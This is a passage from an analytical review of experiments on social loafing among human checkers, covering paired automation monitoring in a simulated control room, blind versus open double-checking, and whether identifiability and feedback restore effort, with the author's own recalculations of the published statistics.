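But to decide how carefully to check, a second reader has to know how well the first one did on this particular document. Suppose she trusts a colleague who usually removes 18 errors, but one day he is ill and removes ten. She still checks less carefully, and five errors get through. Someone who checks reliable software has the same problem when the software processes an unfamiliar kind of document.

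Trust in a first reader can also change with experience. Cymek describes two studies by Marija Bertović in which people searched ultrasound images of a copper component for cracks, pores and other flaws. In one, first inspectors who expected a second inspection found as many flaws as people working alone. In the other, everyone inspected second, and those told that the first inspector was highly experienced found as many flaws as those told only that they would be working with another person.

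The first inspector in that study had found only 66% of the flaws, so both groups could see that he missed many. Cymek concludes that seeing a colleague's mistakes outweighed being told about his experience. That is plausible, but the study tested the effect of the colleague's reputation and had no solo group, so both groups of second inspectors could have loafed equally. Both of Bertović's studies also measured how many flaws people found, not how much effort they made, and people might search for less time without missing many more flaws.

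The results for the copper inspectors and the document readers are therefore consistent, since in both cases people did not do less when they could see mistakes in the first person's work. An employer who praises the first reader to reassure the second may make her check less, at least until she has found a few of his mistakes herself.

### How large the loss is

Cymek calls the losses from loafing moderate, citing the document experiment and Karau and Williams's meta-analysis, where the average loss was 0.44 standard deviations. The detection experiments do not support a single figure, because Harkins and Petty could produce or remove the loss by changing which section of the screen each partner watched.

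A finding of no difference is also weak evidence when the groups are small. Karau and Williams found an average difference of 0.44 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two separate groups, a researcher needs about 80 people in each. With 20 in each, roughly the size of the groups in Cymek's image searches, the chance is only about one in four, and the groups would have to differ by nearly 0.9 standard deviations to raise it to 80%. Cymek chose her sample to detect large differences between people, so a loss of ordinary size could easily go unnoticed.

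The screen-watching, document-checking and group detection studies, like the classic loafing experiments, date from before preregistration was common, so they may exaggerate the losses. The strongest reason to believe them is that the losses appeared when a partner could easily cover for someone, as the theory predicts. Chance or selective reporting would be less likely to produce that pattern across different tasks, although researchers who expect a pattern may also be quicker to notice it.

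### Dividing the material or duplicating it

Harkins and Petty's result suggests that two people should each check their own part of the material. Whether they would find more errors this way than if both read everything depends on why a single reader misses errors.

Suppose first that a reader misses errors only because she runs out of time, and that she finds the same share of the remaining errors in each hour. If she catches 70% in one hour, she catches 91% in two. Two readers who each spend an hour on the whole report also catch 91% together. If they split the report and each spends an hour on one half, every page gets as much time as it would from one reader spending two hours on the whole report, so they again catch 91%. Since the arrangements are equal at full effort, dividing the report is better if sharing the same pages makes the readers loaf even a little. If it led both to stop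 a fifth early, they would catch about 85%.

Now suppose that a quarter of the errors are of a kind that a given reader wouldn't recognise however long she looked, and that she catches 93% of the others in an hour. She still catches 70% overall. If two such readers split the report, each has more time for her half but still can't recognise those errors, so together they catch only about 75%. If both read everything and have unrelated blind spots, they catch 91%, and both could loaf a good deal before splitting became better. If they have the same blind spots, the two arrangements are equal again, at about 75%, and the employer needs a reader with different training to catch more.

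Dividing a report between two readers also removes the backup. If one reader skips the job, a report assigned in full to both still gets a full hour from the other, who catches 70% of the errors. If the report was divided, half of it goes unread, and the remaining reader catches about 45% of all the errors. Readers of a divided report are also unlikely to notice that a figure on page 3 contradicts one on page 40, because neither has read both pages.

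Giving people their own part of a task doesn't guarantee effort either. In a later experiment on a thinking task, people loafed even though the task involved them personally and each could contribute something unique. They did not loaf significantly when they believed their partners wouldn't loaf. So a clerk who is solely responsible for half the invoices might still slow down if she thinks the colleague with the other half is idle.

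Some of these drawbacks disappear if the employer divides the kinds of error instead of the pages. One reader could compare every figure in a report with its source spreadsheet while the other looks up every citation. Both would still go through the whole document, and each would be solely responsible for one kind of error, like a watcher with her own section of the screen. The figures would get only one check, though, so this arrangement suits errors that a careful person nearly always catches.

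For errors that careful people often miss, an employer can use a few reports to test whether two checkers should divide the pages or both read everything. One person spends two hours on a report, and a fresh reader spends one hour on an unmarked copy. If the first person's second hour turns up most of the errors that the fresh reader finds, the first person had missed them for lack of time, and the employer can divide the pages. If the fresh reader finds many errors that the first person still hasn't noticed after two hours, both should read everything.

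## Do two people monitoring the same automation at the same time check it less?

Unlike people who watch a screen for signals or read a document for errors, someone who monitors automation has a machine to rely on. She usually has other work waiting too, so she may skip checks even without a colleague to share them. The aviation experiments couldn't show whether a colleague makes her skip more, because nobody recorded each person's checks. In the simulated control room at the Technische Universität Berlin, the computer records them.

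### Three jobs at once

Each participant in the control room must divide her time among three simultaneous jobs. In one, the screen shows how much of a catalyst the plant has and how much it needs, and she has ten seconds to type in the difference before the figures disappear. The next figures appear two to five seconds later. In another, she opens and closes valves in a fixed order to drain used coolant from two vessels and refill them. The filling speed varies to keep her from settling into a routine, so the fastest possible cycle takes between 14 and 38 seconds.

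Monitoring is the easiest job to neglect. If the person monitoring does nothing, each of the automation's messages disappears after five seconds and another soon follows. If she opens the two readings behind a message, she gets three more seconds for each. If the readings contradict the message, she clicks a button to take manual control. This is easy, but every check takes time she could spend on a sum that is about to disappear.

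In 2007 Domeinski, Manzey and two colleagues used a similar set of competing tasks to compare people who believed they were monitoring automation alone with people who believed a crewmate was monitoring it too. According to Cymek and colleagues' summary, those who thought they had a crewmate cross-checked less often and were more likely to make errors of omission. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) found the same pattern with 46 participants in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*. Neither team compared the combined checks of a pair with those of one person. The solo participants had verified so many messages that a pair had little room to do better (a ceiling effect).

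### A quarter fewer checks

Cymek and colleagues designed their 2016 experiment partly to test this. They recruited 36 people with no experience of the task, all but one of them students, and randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs. After some practice, they worked for about 48 minutes without a break while the system displayed 144 messages.

Paired participants shared only the monitoring, and each remained solely responsible for the sums and the coolant. The experimenters explained that if one partner detected a failure, the program would not alert the other, but the trial would count as correctly checked for both. To make the partnership convincing, they had each person wait for the other to type in a network address before the practice run, although the computers did not really share the task. The pretence seems to have worked, because solo participants gave a median answer of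 4 and paired participants 1.5 when asked on a scale from 1 to 4 how far they were solely responsible for the monitoring.

Participants working alone fully cross-checked an average of 112.28 of the 144 messages (78%), compared with 84.56 (59%) for those working in pairs, about a quarter fewer. Cymek and colleagues label these figures as averages per block, but each block had only 12 messages, so they must be totals for the session. If sharing the job had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. The size of the effect is very uncertain because each group had only 18 people. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the true reduction could be anywhere from 2 to 53 messages per person.

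The paired participants' ratings of their motivation, sense of liability and own performance did not differ significantly from those of the solo participants. The paired participants may not have noticed that they were checking less, or may not have wanted to admit it. An employer would probably not discover the problem by asking two checkers how motivated they were.

Solo participants also checked slightly more as the session went on, perhaps because practice at the other jobs freed some of their attention. Paired participants had the same practice but checked slightly less. Complacency alone can't explain this difference. Perhaps a long run of correct messages makes people more willing to believe that one checker is enough, which would affect only those with a partner.

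Paired participants may have put the time they saved on monitoring into the sums and coolant control. Cymek and colleagues recorded performance on both jobs but did not report it, so it is unclear whether participants did less work overall or moved their effort to the jobs that were theirs alone. Moving effort would be less worrying in a real plant, because better coolant control also has value, and it would suggest a different remedy, such as giving operators fewer competing jobs.

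### What the pairs covered

The average pair score was 125.00 out of 144 messages. If two people each verify 78% of the messages and skip the rest independently, about 5% are skipped by both, and together they cover 137. If each verifies 59%, they cover 119.

| Who checks | Messages verified, out of 144 | Messages nobody verified |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (observed) | 112 | 32 |
| Two people at the solo rate (calculated) | 137 | 7 |
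| Two people at the shared rate (calculated) | 119 | 25 |
| Actual pairs (observed) | 125 | 19 |

A second person who worked as hard as a solo participant should have added about 25 verified messages, but the actual second person added 13. Partners made 169 full cross-checks together, 1.5 times as many as one solo participant, but they duplicated work by both verifying the same message 44 times. If they had divided the messages beforehand, 169 checks would have been enough to cover all 144. The experimenters had told them not to talk, but operators in a real control room could divide the work this way.

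The pairs did slightly better than the 119 messages expected at the shared rate. They couldn't have coordinated, because a partition also stopped them from seeing each other's screens. With only nine pairs, chance is a likely explanation. Differences between participants may also have contributed, since the published statistics imply that they varied a great deal in how much they checked. A diligent person paired with a careless one covers more messages than two average people do. For example, partners who verify 80% and 37% of messages average about 59%, but together they cover 126 messages.

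The pairs fell short of 137 because each partner checked less. Shared blind spots don't explain the shortfall, since overall, partners skipped the same messages no more often than expected by chance.

### Whether the second person helped

Cymek and colleagues found no significant difference between the 125 messages that pairs verified and the 112 that solo participants verified. They conclude in the abstract that loafing can "fully" cancel the gain from a second person, but in the discussion they say it can "largely" do so, which fits the numbers better. Pairs left 19 messages unverified, compared with 32 for solo participants, and that 40% reduction would matter in practice if it were real.

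The experiment was too small to show whether a second person adds anything. By a similar rough calculation, the results are compatible with a true difference anywhere from 6 messages fewer than a solo participant to 31 more. That range includes both no gain and the full gain of 25 messages that two people would achieve if neither loafed.

Even this range is probably too narrow, because Cymek and colleagues seem to have entered each pair's score twice, once for each partner, which overstates the amount of evidence. A test of this kind has as many degrees of freedom as there are separate scores, minus the number of groups. Eighteen solo participants and nine pairs make 27 scores, which gives 25 degrees of freedom. The team reports 34, the number for 36 scores. Counting each pair once would widen the range but would not make the advantage significant.

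The pairs clearly outperformed solo participants in the first two blocks (about eight minutes), but then the solo participants improved, and the pairs' lead almost vanished in every later block except the ninth. If the trends continued through a long shift until solo operators verified 90% of messages and paired operators 50% each, a pair would cover 75%, less than one person working alone. But the trends were slight, and 48 minutes is too short to show whether they would go that far.

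Adding a third person could help or do nothing, depending on how loafing grows with the size of the crew. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan in which each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Under that assumption, crews of two or three do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. In the Berlin control room, adding a partner lowered each person's rate by 19 percentage points, to 59%. If a third monitor lowered it by another 19, to about 39%, the three would cover 112 messages, the same as one person alone. If a third monitor caused no further drop, as the rope-pulling results roughly suggest, the three would cover 134. The Berlin participants worked only alone or in pairs, so their results can't show which is right.

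### Failures, attention and real operators

Since the automation never failed, participants never caught an error by checking. Catching one wrong message might lead people to verify everything, with or without a partner, and that might close the gap between the groups. Later experiments with the same kind of task did include failures. According to *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs did not outperform solo participants.

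Click counts can also miss lapses of attention. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students inspected pictures of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had marked the defects it found. Both groups uncovered almost the whole of each board and took their time, contrary to the preregistered prediction that students working with the robot would search less. But students working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. If paired participants in the control room also looked at readings with less attention, the drop in clicks understates the drop in checking.

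The circuit-board result could also come from the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. Students working alone had 96 defects to find in 320 pictures, while students working with the robot had only five that it had not marked. The second group might therefore have missed more defects even without loafing. The control-room experiment avoids this problem because both groups saw equally flawless automation and the outcome was the number of checks.

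It is less clear how professional operators would behave. The participants received 15 euros or course credit for the session, and no real plant depended on them. Operators who could be hurt in an explosion have a stronger reason to check. But they may also have seen the automation work correctly for years instead of 48 minutes, and their other duties matter more than simulated sums, which could lead them to check less. The agreement between the Berlin experiments is weak evidence about professionals, since Manzey was an author of the 2007, 2013 and 2016 studies and all three used similar tasks. Loafing in these tasks seems repeatable, but a separate laboratory's test with trained operators would be better evidence about real control rooms.

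### Expecting a careless partner

Participants in the 2016 experiment couldn't tell how much their partner was checking. Colleagues who work together for months usually form an opinion of each other, and someone who thinks a partner is weak may work harder to make up for it, which is called social compensation. The title of Domeinski and colleagues' 2007 paper names both this effect and loafing. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) describes a related study that Marold carried out in 2011 with imaginary partners. Marold told some participants that their partner was motivated to do well and others that the partner might loaf, and gave a third group no such information.

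People who heard nothing about their partner, or who thought their partner was motivated, checked the automation less than people working alone. Those who had heard that their partner might loaf put in more effort, which fits the Collective Effort Model.

Bertović gives no figures for the effect and does not say whether the warned participants checked more than solo participants or only more than other participants with partners. Marold had predicted only that a warning would reduce loafing. If the warning brought participants back to the solo rate, they had stopped loafing but were not doing extra checking for their partner.

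The difference matters when the partner is careless. Suppose one operator verifies nothing, and the other knows this and checks at the solo rate from the 2016 experiment. Together they cover 112 of the 144 messages, the same number she would cover alone. To match two people who each check at the solo rate, she would have to verify 137 messages herself while keeping up with the sums and the coolant. If the partner still verifies 59% and she returns to the solo rate, the pair covers 131.

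To use this effect, an employer would have to warn each checker about the other. If both warnings were false and both people went back to the solo rate, they would cover 137 messages. But each might then notice how careful the other was, which would give them a reason to check less again.

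## Does it matter who checks first and what the second checker sees?

Two operators who watch the same messages at the same time have the same reasons to leave a check to each other, but their reasons differ when one checks after the other. The first checker may think that someone will catch whatever she misses. The second may think that few errors are left, and if she can see her colleague's findings, she can judge how far to rely on them.

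Cymek used the research on loafing to predict that two people checking blind would loaf about equally, because they do the same work and nobody sees which of them found what. In open checking, she expected the first person to keep working, knowing that a colleague would see the findings, and the second to ease off after noticing that the first rarely missed anything.

### When neither checker sees the other's findings

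In 2022 Cymek and Dietrich Manzey published two experiments in which participants did three jobs at once. One job was to check the quality of chemical products, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair. In the blind experiment, the researchers found no loafing in either position. Pairs together checked more products and found more defects than people working alone, according to Cymek's summary.

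She then made the same comparison using her image searches, which simulate the double reading of mammograms, as the participants' only task. Everyone saw the same 320 images, four at a time. One image in ten contained an E, and each block of 80 images contained nine Es. To hurry people, the frame around the images turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink after 36. In the blind experiment, 20 people worked alone, 19 checked first and 21 checked second. Those who checked second waited about eight minutes before their partner's first folder seemed to arrive.

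Neither first nor second checkers showed any loafing. Solo and first checkers uncovered 89% of each image on average and second checkers 87%, and all three groups searched for about the same time. Solo checkers found 3.58 of the nine Es in a block, first checkers 4.47 and second checkers 4.10. The people with partners found more, but the differences were not statistically significant. First and second checkers both gave average answers below 2 on a scale from 1 to 7 when asked whether they had occasionally relied on their partner to get a short rest.

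With no loafing, the second person helped a great deal. Pairs found 6.38 of the nine Es (71%), while solo checkers found 40%. Pairs also raised more false alarms, three in 320 images compared with 1.6, but both rates are very low.

Cymek used the usual formula for pairs to compare her pairs with what two independent solo checkers should achieve. A solo checker missed 5.42 of the nine Es on average, so two should together find 1 − (5.42/9)², or 63.7%. She prints 64.93%, which does not follow from the formula. The pairs did better than either figure, so the slip doesn't affect her conclusion that they found slightly more than two independent people would.

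But that comparison uses the solo checkers' catch rate, which happened to be lower than that of the people in pairs. If a first checker who finds 4.47 Es and a second who finds 4.10 miss them independently, together they should find 73%. The real pairs found 71%. By the formula for shared misses, the correlation between the partners' misses was only about 0.07. So the pairs did well because each member searched well, and because strangers who look for letters in random places have little tendency to miss the same ones.

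An experiment with groups this small could easily miss a loss of average size, but this one is more informative because its results leaned the other way. A rough calculation from the published statistics puts the true effect of checking second between 0.35 fewer and 1.4 more Es found per block than by a solo checker. With a loafing effect of average size, second checkers would have found about 0.6 fewer. The experiment therefore can't rule out a loss of up to about 10% of the Es a second checker would find, but it makes a loss of 18%, like the shouters', unlikely.

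Bertović studied only the first checker, in an experiment with 29 trainees and researchers in materials testing. They searched for 37 marks that could indicate flaws in 20 ultrasonic images of a copper component from a spent nuclear fuel canister, and measured the size of each mark. Everyone did the task twice, once after hearing that they were working alone and once after hearing that a partner would repeat it. On average they missed one mark in both conditions, and measured five wrongly when they thought they were working alone and six when they expected a partner.

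Comparing people with themselves is a sensitive method because it removes differences between individuals. But when a group working alone misses only one mark in 37, it is very hard to tell a careful search from an adequate one. Bertović also suspects that participants approached the two rounds in the same way, and that some realised they were repeating the task. Participants sat with classmates or colleagues and may have assumed that one of them was the partner. They may also have wanted to learn a skill they would need at work.

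All three studies agree, but their results are hard to reconcile with the Berlin control room experiment. People there also could not see their partner's results and were also told that only the team's performance would count, yet they cross-checked a quarter less. Their other jobs can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the 2022 blind experiment had other jobs too. Perhaps timing matters. An operator who ignores a message knows that her partner is looking at it at the same moment and could deal with it, while someone who checks first has a batch that nobody has checked yet. This is only a guess, because none of these experiments tested both parallel and blind sequential pairs on the same task.

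### When the second checker sees the first one's marks

In the open experiment that Cymek and Manzey published in 2022, by contrast, second checkers saw the quality ratings of a highly reliable partner and verified far fewer products than solo checkers did. *Lean back or lean in?* adds that they checked less over time, as they learned that the partner made almost no mistakes, and so missed more of the defects the partner had overlooked. The first checkers, who knew that a colleague would see their ratings, did not loaf.

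Cymek reports that the second checkers did not put the effort they saved into the job that was theirs alone. Paired operators in the control-room experiment might have skipped cross-checks to do their sums better, but at least in this related task, people who relied on a partner simply did less. Even so, the pairs again checked more products and found more defects than solo checkers.

Cymek's open version of the image search had 19 people in each group. Second checkers saw red squares that seemed to come from their partner and could remove any they disagreed with. The scripted partner marked all 27 Es in the first three blocks and raised no false alarms. In the last block it marked none of the nine Es, to imitate a reliable colleague who has become tired or distracted.

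| Open checking | Solo checker | First checker | Second checker | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent on each image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Share of each image uncovered | 89% | 91% | 87% | 98% |
| Es found in the last block, out of 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| False alarms in 320 images | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

Second checkers spent 21% less time on each image than first checkers, a significant difference. Neither group differed significantly from solo checkers, so by the strict definition nobody loafed. First checkers seem to have worked a little harder than solo checkers, and second checkers a little less hard. The first checkers' extra time came close to significance (p = 0.072, misprinted as 0.72 in Cymek's discussion). Cymek suggests that knowing a colleague will see your work may increase effort as well as prevent loafing.

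This result is weaker evidence about loafing than the blind one. By the same kind of rough calculation, the second checkers' true search time could be anywhere from 23% shorter to 8% longer than a solo checker's, so the study could have missed a loss almost as large as the one in the control room. The count of Es is even less certain, because second checkers had only nine chances to find something their partner had missed. The results are compatible with their finding half as many as a solo checker or 40% more.

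The second checkers may also have become suspicious during the last block. The other groups uncovered less of each image as the session went on, but the share the second checkers uncovered held steady and rose slightly at the end. Cymek thinks they noticed their partner's misses. Finding an unmarked E gives a checker a reason to search the remaining images properly, so the second checkers' results in the last block probably reflect both carelessness from trusting their partner and alertness after they stopped. A checker whose colleague misses only one error all day would get no such warning.

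Second checkers raised about a quarter as many false alarms as solo checkers, a significant difference. Cymek attributes this to a stricter criterion, with second checkers marking an image only when they were sure. But a stricter criterion should also have made them find fewer Es. If I treat each image as one opportunity for a false alarm, a change of criterion large enough to explain the result would have lowered the number of Es they found in the last block from about three to two. They found three, although with so few Es the difference could be chance. Alternatively, seeing 27 correctly marked Es may have taught them what an E looks like in a blurred image, so they stopped mistaking patches of noise for one.

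Cymek calculated the pair scores in the open experiment by combining the Es found by a real first checker with those found by a real second checker, but the second checker had seen the scripted marks, not the first checker's. The real first checkers found fewer than half of the Es, and a second checker who saw such patchy marks might have searched much harder than these participants did. The 67% that pairs found in the last block is therefore an estimate of what two such people would find between them, since neither reviewed the other's work. The pairs again did better than two independent solo checkers, for whom the formula gives 58.6% and the paper 62.79%.

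Cymek concludes that neither blind nor open checking was clearly better for the pair. That holds for her two experiments, where pairs found 70% of the Es in the last block with blind checking and 67% with open checking. But no second checker responded to a real colleague's work, so the comparison can't show how an open pair would perform when the first person is mediocre.

### Seeing a partner's mistakes

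Bertović's other experiment comes closer to that situation. She gave 55 people a report on the same ultrasonic images, supposedly from another inspector, and asked them to check it. The report left out three marks, gave the wrong size for eight and included two false alarms. She had planned nine mistakes, but a later computer check found 13. Cymek reports that this inspector detected 66% of the flaws, but that figure probably counts mistakes of every kind, since about a third of the report was wrong in some way. Bertović puts his detection rate at about 92%, with 78% sized correctly.

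Only five of the 55 participants thought their partner had done better than they had, whatever they had heard about his experience. Their versions contained more of the real marks and fewer false alarms than his report did. Bertović concludes that they were compensating for a weak partner.

I doubt the experiment shows this. Anyone who starts with a report listing 34 of 37 marks can improve it by adding one, even with very little effort. The experiment also had no solo group for comparison, as Bertović acknowledges. She argues that a solo version of the task is impossible because anyone checking another person's report is part of a pair. But an experimenter could tell some participants that the report came from an old file and that they alone would be responsible for the corrected version.

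The second checkers' versions contained as many sizing errors, on average, as the report they started from, which fits the idea that people go easy on work that seems finished. A missing mark shows up as a bright spot with no outline, and a false alarm as an outline with nothing bright inside, but a wrong size looks right until someone measures it again, pixel by pixel.

### Competing tasks

Second checkers cut their effort sharply in Cymek and Manzey's open experiment but not significantly in the open image search. Cymek's preferred explanation is that the 2022 participants had two other tasks to do at the same time. That would fit findings that busy people leave more to a machine. It is easy to accept a reliable colleague's rating while hurrying to finish a sum before it disappears from the screen.

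The experiments differed in other ways, though. The image search was much harder, and solo checkers found fewer than half of the Es. Harkins and Petty's watchers stopped loafing when the signals were hard to detect, and the same may have happened here. The coloured frame could also have reduced differences between the groups by setting everyone the same pace of about nine seconds per image. Hurrying would also have gained the second checkers nothing except perhaps an earlier finish.

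The two tasks also presented the partner's findings differently, but this difference should have produced the opposite result. In the chemical task, an alert showed only that a product was faulty, and confirming it meant checking every measurement. In the image search, a red square showed exactly where the E was, so a second checker could confirm it at a glance and skim everything outside the squares. Cymek expected this to encourage loafing. Either the competing jobs outweighed this effect, or people don't exploit the marks as readily as one would expect.

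To settle this, she recommends giving people the same checking task with and without other work. Until someone does, an office that uses open checking should probably assume that it resembles the chemical task more than the image search, because most people who check invoices or reports have other work to do with any time they save.

### When the first checker is a machine

Many people who check automated output are already second checkers who can see the first check, because the software marks doubtful items before they begin. Invoice-reading software, for example, may highlight amounts it read with low confidence, and a clerk then checks the page with those highlights visible.

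The circuit-board experiment in *Lean back or lean in?* imitated this with a robot arm that moved a camera over the boards but did not inspect them. The researchers scripted its marks, which covered all 72 defects in the first three blocks and 19 of 24 in the last. Twenty students checked the boards after the robot, and 22 checked them without its marks. The second group also saw the robot at work but were told it was inspecting different boards, so its presence alone could not explain a difference between the groups.

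Both groups began at about 19 seconds per board and sped up to 11, and they gave similar answers when asked how hard they had worked and how responsible they felt. But the students who worked with the robot found fewer of the five defects it missed, 3.3 compared with 4.2 for the other group. The researchers compare this to an earlier study of what they call looking but not seeing, in which people opened the information that would have revealed an automated assistant's error but did not notice it, and afterwards could not say what the information had been.

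The evidence for this difference is not strong. The published p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The evidence also rests on just five defects. Results varied more among the students with the robot than among the rest, which suggests that some of them stayed alert while others missed most of what the robot had missed.

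The researchers describe the result as a possible case of social loafing, but automation complacency would look the same, because the machine is both the partner and the thing people may trust too much. Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues would call the result algorithmic loafing. An experiment could distinguish loafing from complacency by telling half of the participants that the identical marks came from a human inspector. A 2020 study by Linda Onnasch and a colleague compared human and robot partners, but on a task that involved no checking. People filled gift bags with cotton balls alone, with another person or with a robot, and they filled about as many in each case. Those who worked with the robot tended to report the least effort.

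An employer would not see the problem in records of time spent and area searched, which were about the same in both groups. The researchers found it only by using defects they already knew about.

The robot still helped a lot. Students working alone found 77 of the 96 defects, or about 80%. The robot marked 91, and the students who followed it found on average 3.3 of the remaining five. If they left its correct marks in place, they and the robot together caught about 94. With full attention they would have caught 95. Their lapse let about one more defect through, because the robot had left so few to find.

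The harm would be greater on a day when the robot failed badly. Suppose it fails on a new type of board and marks none of the 24 defects in a block. A student working alone would find about 19. Students who have come to trust the robot would find about 15, if their detection rate fell by the same proportion as in the experiment. An organisation most needs a human checker on such days, but by then the checker has spent weeks learning that the robot is nearly always right.

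### What openness buys and costs

A second checker who can see the first one's marks has a chance to correct any false alarms among them. None of these experiments with scripted marks tested this properly, because the partner in the image search never raised a false alarm and the one in Bertović's report raised only two.

In an invented example, software reads 1,000 invoices and makes an error in 20 of them. Working alone, each of two clerks would catch 70% of the errors and wrongly flag 5% of the correct invoices. In open checking, the second clerk looks again at every invoice the first one flagged. She withdraws 80% of the false flags but also 10% of the correct ones. She checks the invoices her colleague passed less carefully, catching half of the remaining errors and wrongly flagging 2% of the correct invoices.

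| Arrangement | Errors caught, out of 20 | Correct invoices wrongly flagged, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| One clerk alone | 14 | 49 |
| Blind, and either clerk's flag counts | 18.2 | 96 |
| Open | 15.6 | 28 |
| Blind, then both review all the flags together | 16.4 | 19 |

Compared with blind checking, open checking misses 2.6 more errors but raises 67 fewer false alarms, or about 26 fewer for each additional error missed. Blind checking is better if a false alarm takes a two-minute phone call to resolve and a wrong payment costs hundreds of euros, but open checking may be better if every flag delays a shipment by a day. Open checking misses some errors because the second clerk searches less carefully. If she searched the invoices that her colleague had passed as carefully as she would alone, open checking would catch 16.8 errors, with 56 false alarms.

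The arrangement in the last row of the table combines the advantages of both. The clerks search separately and then compare their findings, so neither can rely on the other during the search, but they can still discuss the doubtful flags. If the review weeds out flags at the same rates as before, this arrangement does better than the open one on both counts. However, it takes two full searches and a meeting, and an organisation that introduced open checking to save time may not want to spend that much time.

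German rules for nuclear plants already require something similar. An inspector for the plant's owner and one for the authorities each test certain components by hand, without seeing the other's results, and then discuss them until they more or less agree. Bertović points out that the two are often less independent than this suggests, because the profession is small, so they may know each other, and both have probably seen the previous inspection's results. Practitioners elsewhere, including in the chemical industry, told her that a second person usually looks only after the first has found a defect, and that most often the supervisor just checks the reporting sheet.

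In the invoice example, if the second clerk looked only at the flagged invoices, like the airport screener's colleague, the two clerks together would catch 12.6 errors, fewer than one clerk alone.

Open checking can also serve as training. Cymek suggests having trainee screeners check second, after a colleague who is good but not perfect. The colleague's correct marks would teach them what to look for, and the occasional miss would show them that their own search can add something. Trainees who followed a near-perfect colleague would learn that they had nothing to contribute.

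The order matters for experienced staff too, at least when the second checker can see the first one's findings. Cymek cites interviews with hospital staff who double-check medicine doses, in which deference to authority came up as one of the risks. In Conte and Jacobs's document experiment, second readers spent less time when they followed a highly reliable reader. If the senior colleague always checks first, the junior therefore has good reason to agree. If the junior goes first, she knows that someone whose opinion she values will see her work, and the senior has reason to expect mistakes. If neither sees the other's findings, the order should make little difference.

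## Does making each checker identifiable restore effort?

Kipling Williams, Stephen Harkins and Bibb Latané reported in 1981 that people cheering in groups stopped loafing when each person had a microphone. To find out why the microphones mattered, they ran a second experiment in which students cheered alone and in what they believed were groups. Some students believed that the experimenters could always measure each person's noise, and others believed that they never could, even when a student cheered alone. A third set believed that the experimenters could measure them individually only when they cheered alone, as in the earlier studies.

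Students who thought their individual cheering could always be measured cheered as loudly in groups as they did alone. Those who thought it could be measured only when they were alone cheered less loudly in groups, which is the usual loafing result. Those who thought it could never be measured made little effort both in groups and alone. Groups seem to have lowered effort by hiding what each person was doing.

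The last result complicates the comparison between pairs and solo checkers. In a laboratory, the experimenter can always trace a solo checker's work to her. In an office, nobody may be looking at the work of someone who checks software output alone, which puts her in the same position as the students whose work could never be measured. Giving her a partner would lower her effort very little, because it would already be low. If an employer finds that solo and paired staff check equally carefully, both groups may be diligent or both may be careless.

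### A name needs a standard

Harkins later argued that identifiability matters because it makes evaluation possible. Seitchik and Harkins (2014) define evaluation as a judgment of how much someone has produced or how good it is. Whoever makes the judgment has to be able to compare the work with a criterion, which can be social, such as the scores of earlier participants, or objective, such as the score for getting every problem right.

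In 1985 Harkins and Jeffrey Jackson showed that making people identifiable has little effect if there is no standard for judging their work. They asked people to list uses for an object. People whose lists the experimenters could identify produced more uses, but only if they thought the others had the same object, so that someone could compare the lists. If they thought everyone had a different object, they loafed much as anonymous people did.

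When a clerk signs her name to four flagged invoices in a batch of 500, neither she nor her manager can tell whether those four are all the errors in the batch or a third of them.

When two people check the same batch without seeing each other's flags, each person's results give a standard for judging the other's, if the employer keeps both lists. Suppose that one clerk finds eight errors, her colleague finds ten, and six errors are on both lists. She caught six of his ten, which suggests that she catches about 60% of errors. He caught six of her eight, which suggests about 75%. If their misses are unrelated, the batch contained about 8 × 10 / 6 errors, or 13, and together they found 12. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, from the number of tagged animals that turn up in a second catch. Errors that both clerks tend to miss are usually on neither list, so the estimates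 make both clerks look better than they are. The lists still show how the two compare, but an employer who merges them loses that information.

Letting people evaluate themselves or their group can also restore effort, without a manager judging them. People watching a screen for signals performed better when they could evaluate themselves, and in 1989 Harkins and Szymanski tested whether group evaluation had the same effect. They used one task in which people had to produce as much as possible and another in which they had to get as close as possible to a desired result. In both, giving the group a standard for evaluating its own performance eliminated loafing. For two clerks, a weekly notice that they had jointly caught 43 of 50 known errors might be enough, without anyone tracking them individually.

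This is hard to reconcile with the Berlin control-room experiment, where Cymek and colleagues told paired participants that the team's performance would be evaluated, and the participants loafed anyway. The instructions, as the paper describes them, gave no figure for what a good team would achieve, so participants expected to be evaluated but had no standard to judge themselves by. They also had sums and coolant to attend to, so they could put their effort elsewhere. Giving some pairs a target number of cross-checks would show whether the missing standard explains the loafing.

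### A promise of individual feedback

Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel had already included individual feedback in their 2013 study. They divided 46 people among three versions of the control-room task. Some monitored the automation alone, some shared the monitoring with a crewmate, and some shared it while the experimenters tracked each person's performance to give individual feedback. The study found clear loafing among people who shared the monitoring. Groups of about 15 people are too small to show much about the feedback, though, because the study had a good chance of detecting only effects larger than a full standard deviation.

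Cymek tested the same remedy in the two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. Participants again had several jobs at once, including monitoring and cross-checking an automated system. Some monitored it alone and others with a partner. Some of the paired participants learned that only the team's performance would count, while the rest expected individual feedback after the experiment. This time the automation sometimes failed, so Cymek could count the failures people found as well as their cross-checks.

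In Cymek's study, participants who expected only a team evaluation made significantly fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures. Even when Cymek combined the partners' results, these pairs did no better than one person working alone. Participants who expected individual feedback made about as many cross-checks and found about as many failures as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

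By the formula for pairs, a 25% loss from loafing cancels the whole benefit of a partner only if solo participants find at least about 89% of failures. At that level, two people working at full effort would find about 99%, so restoring their effort would cut missed failures from about 11% to about 1%. If solo participants found only 60%, two loafing partners should still find about 70%. Finding no gain in that case would suggest that the partners missed the same failures or that the study had too few participants to detect the gain.

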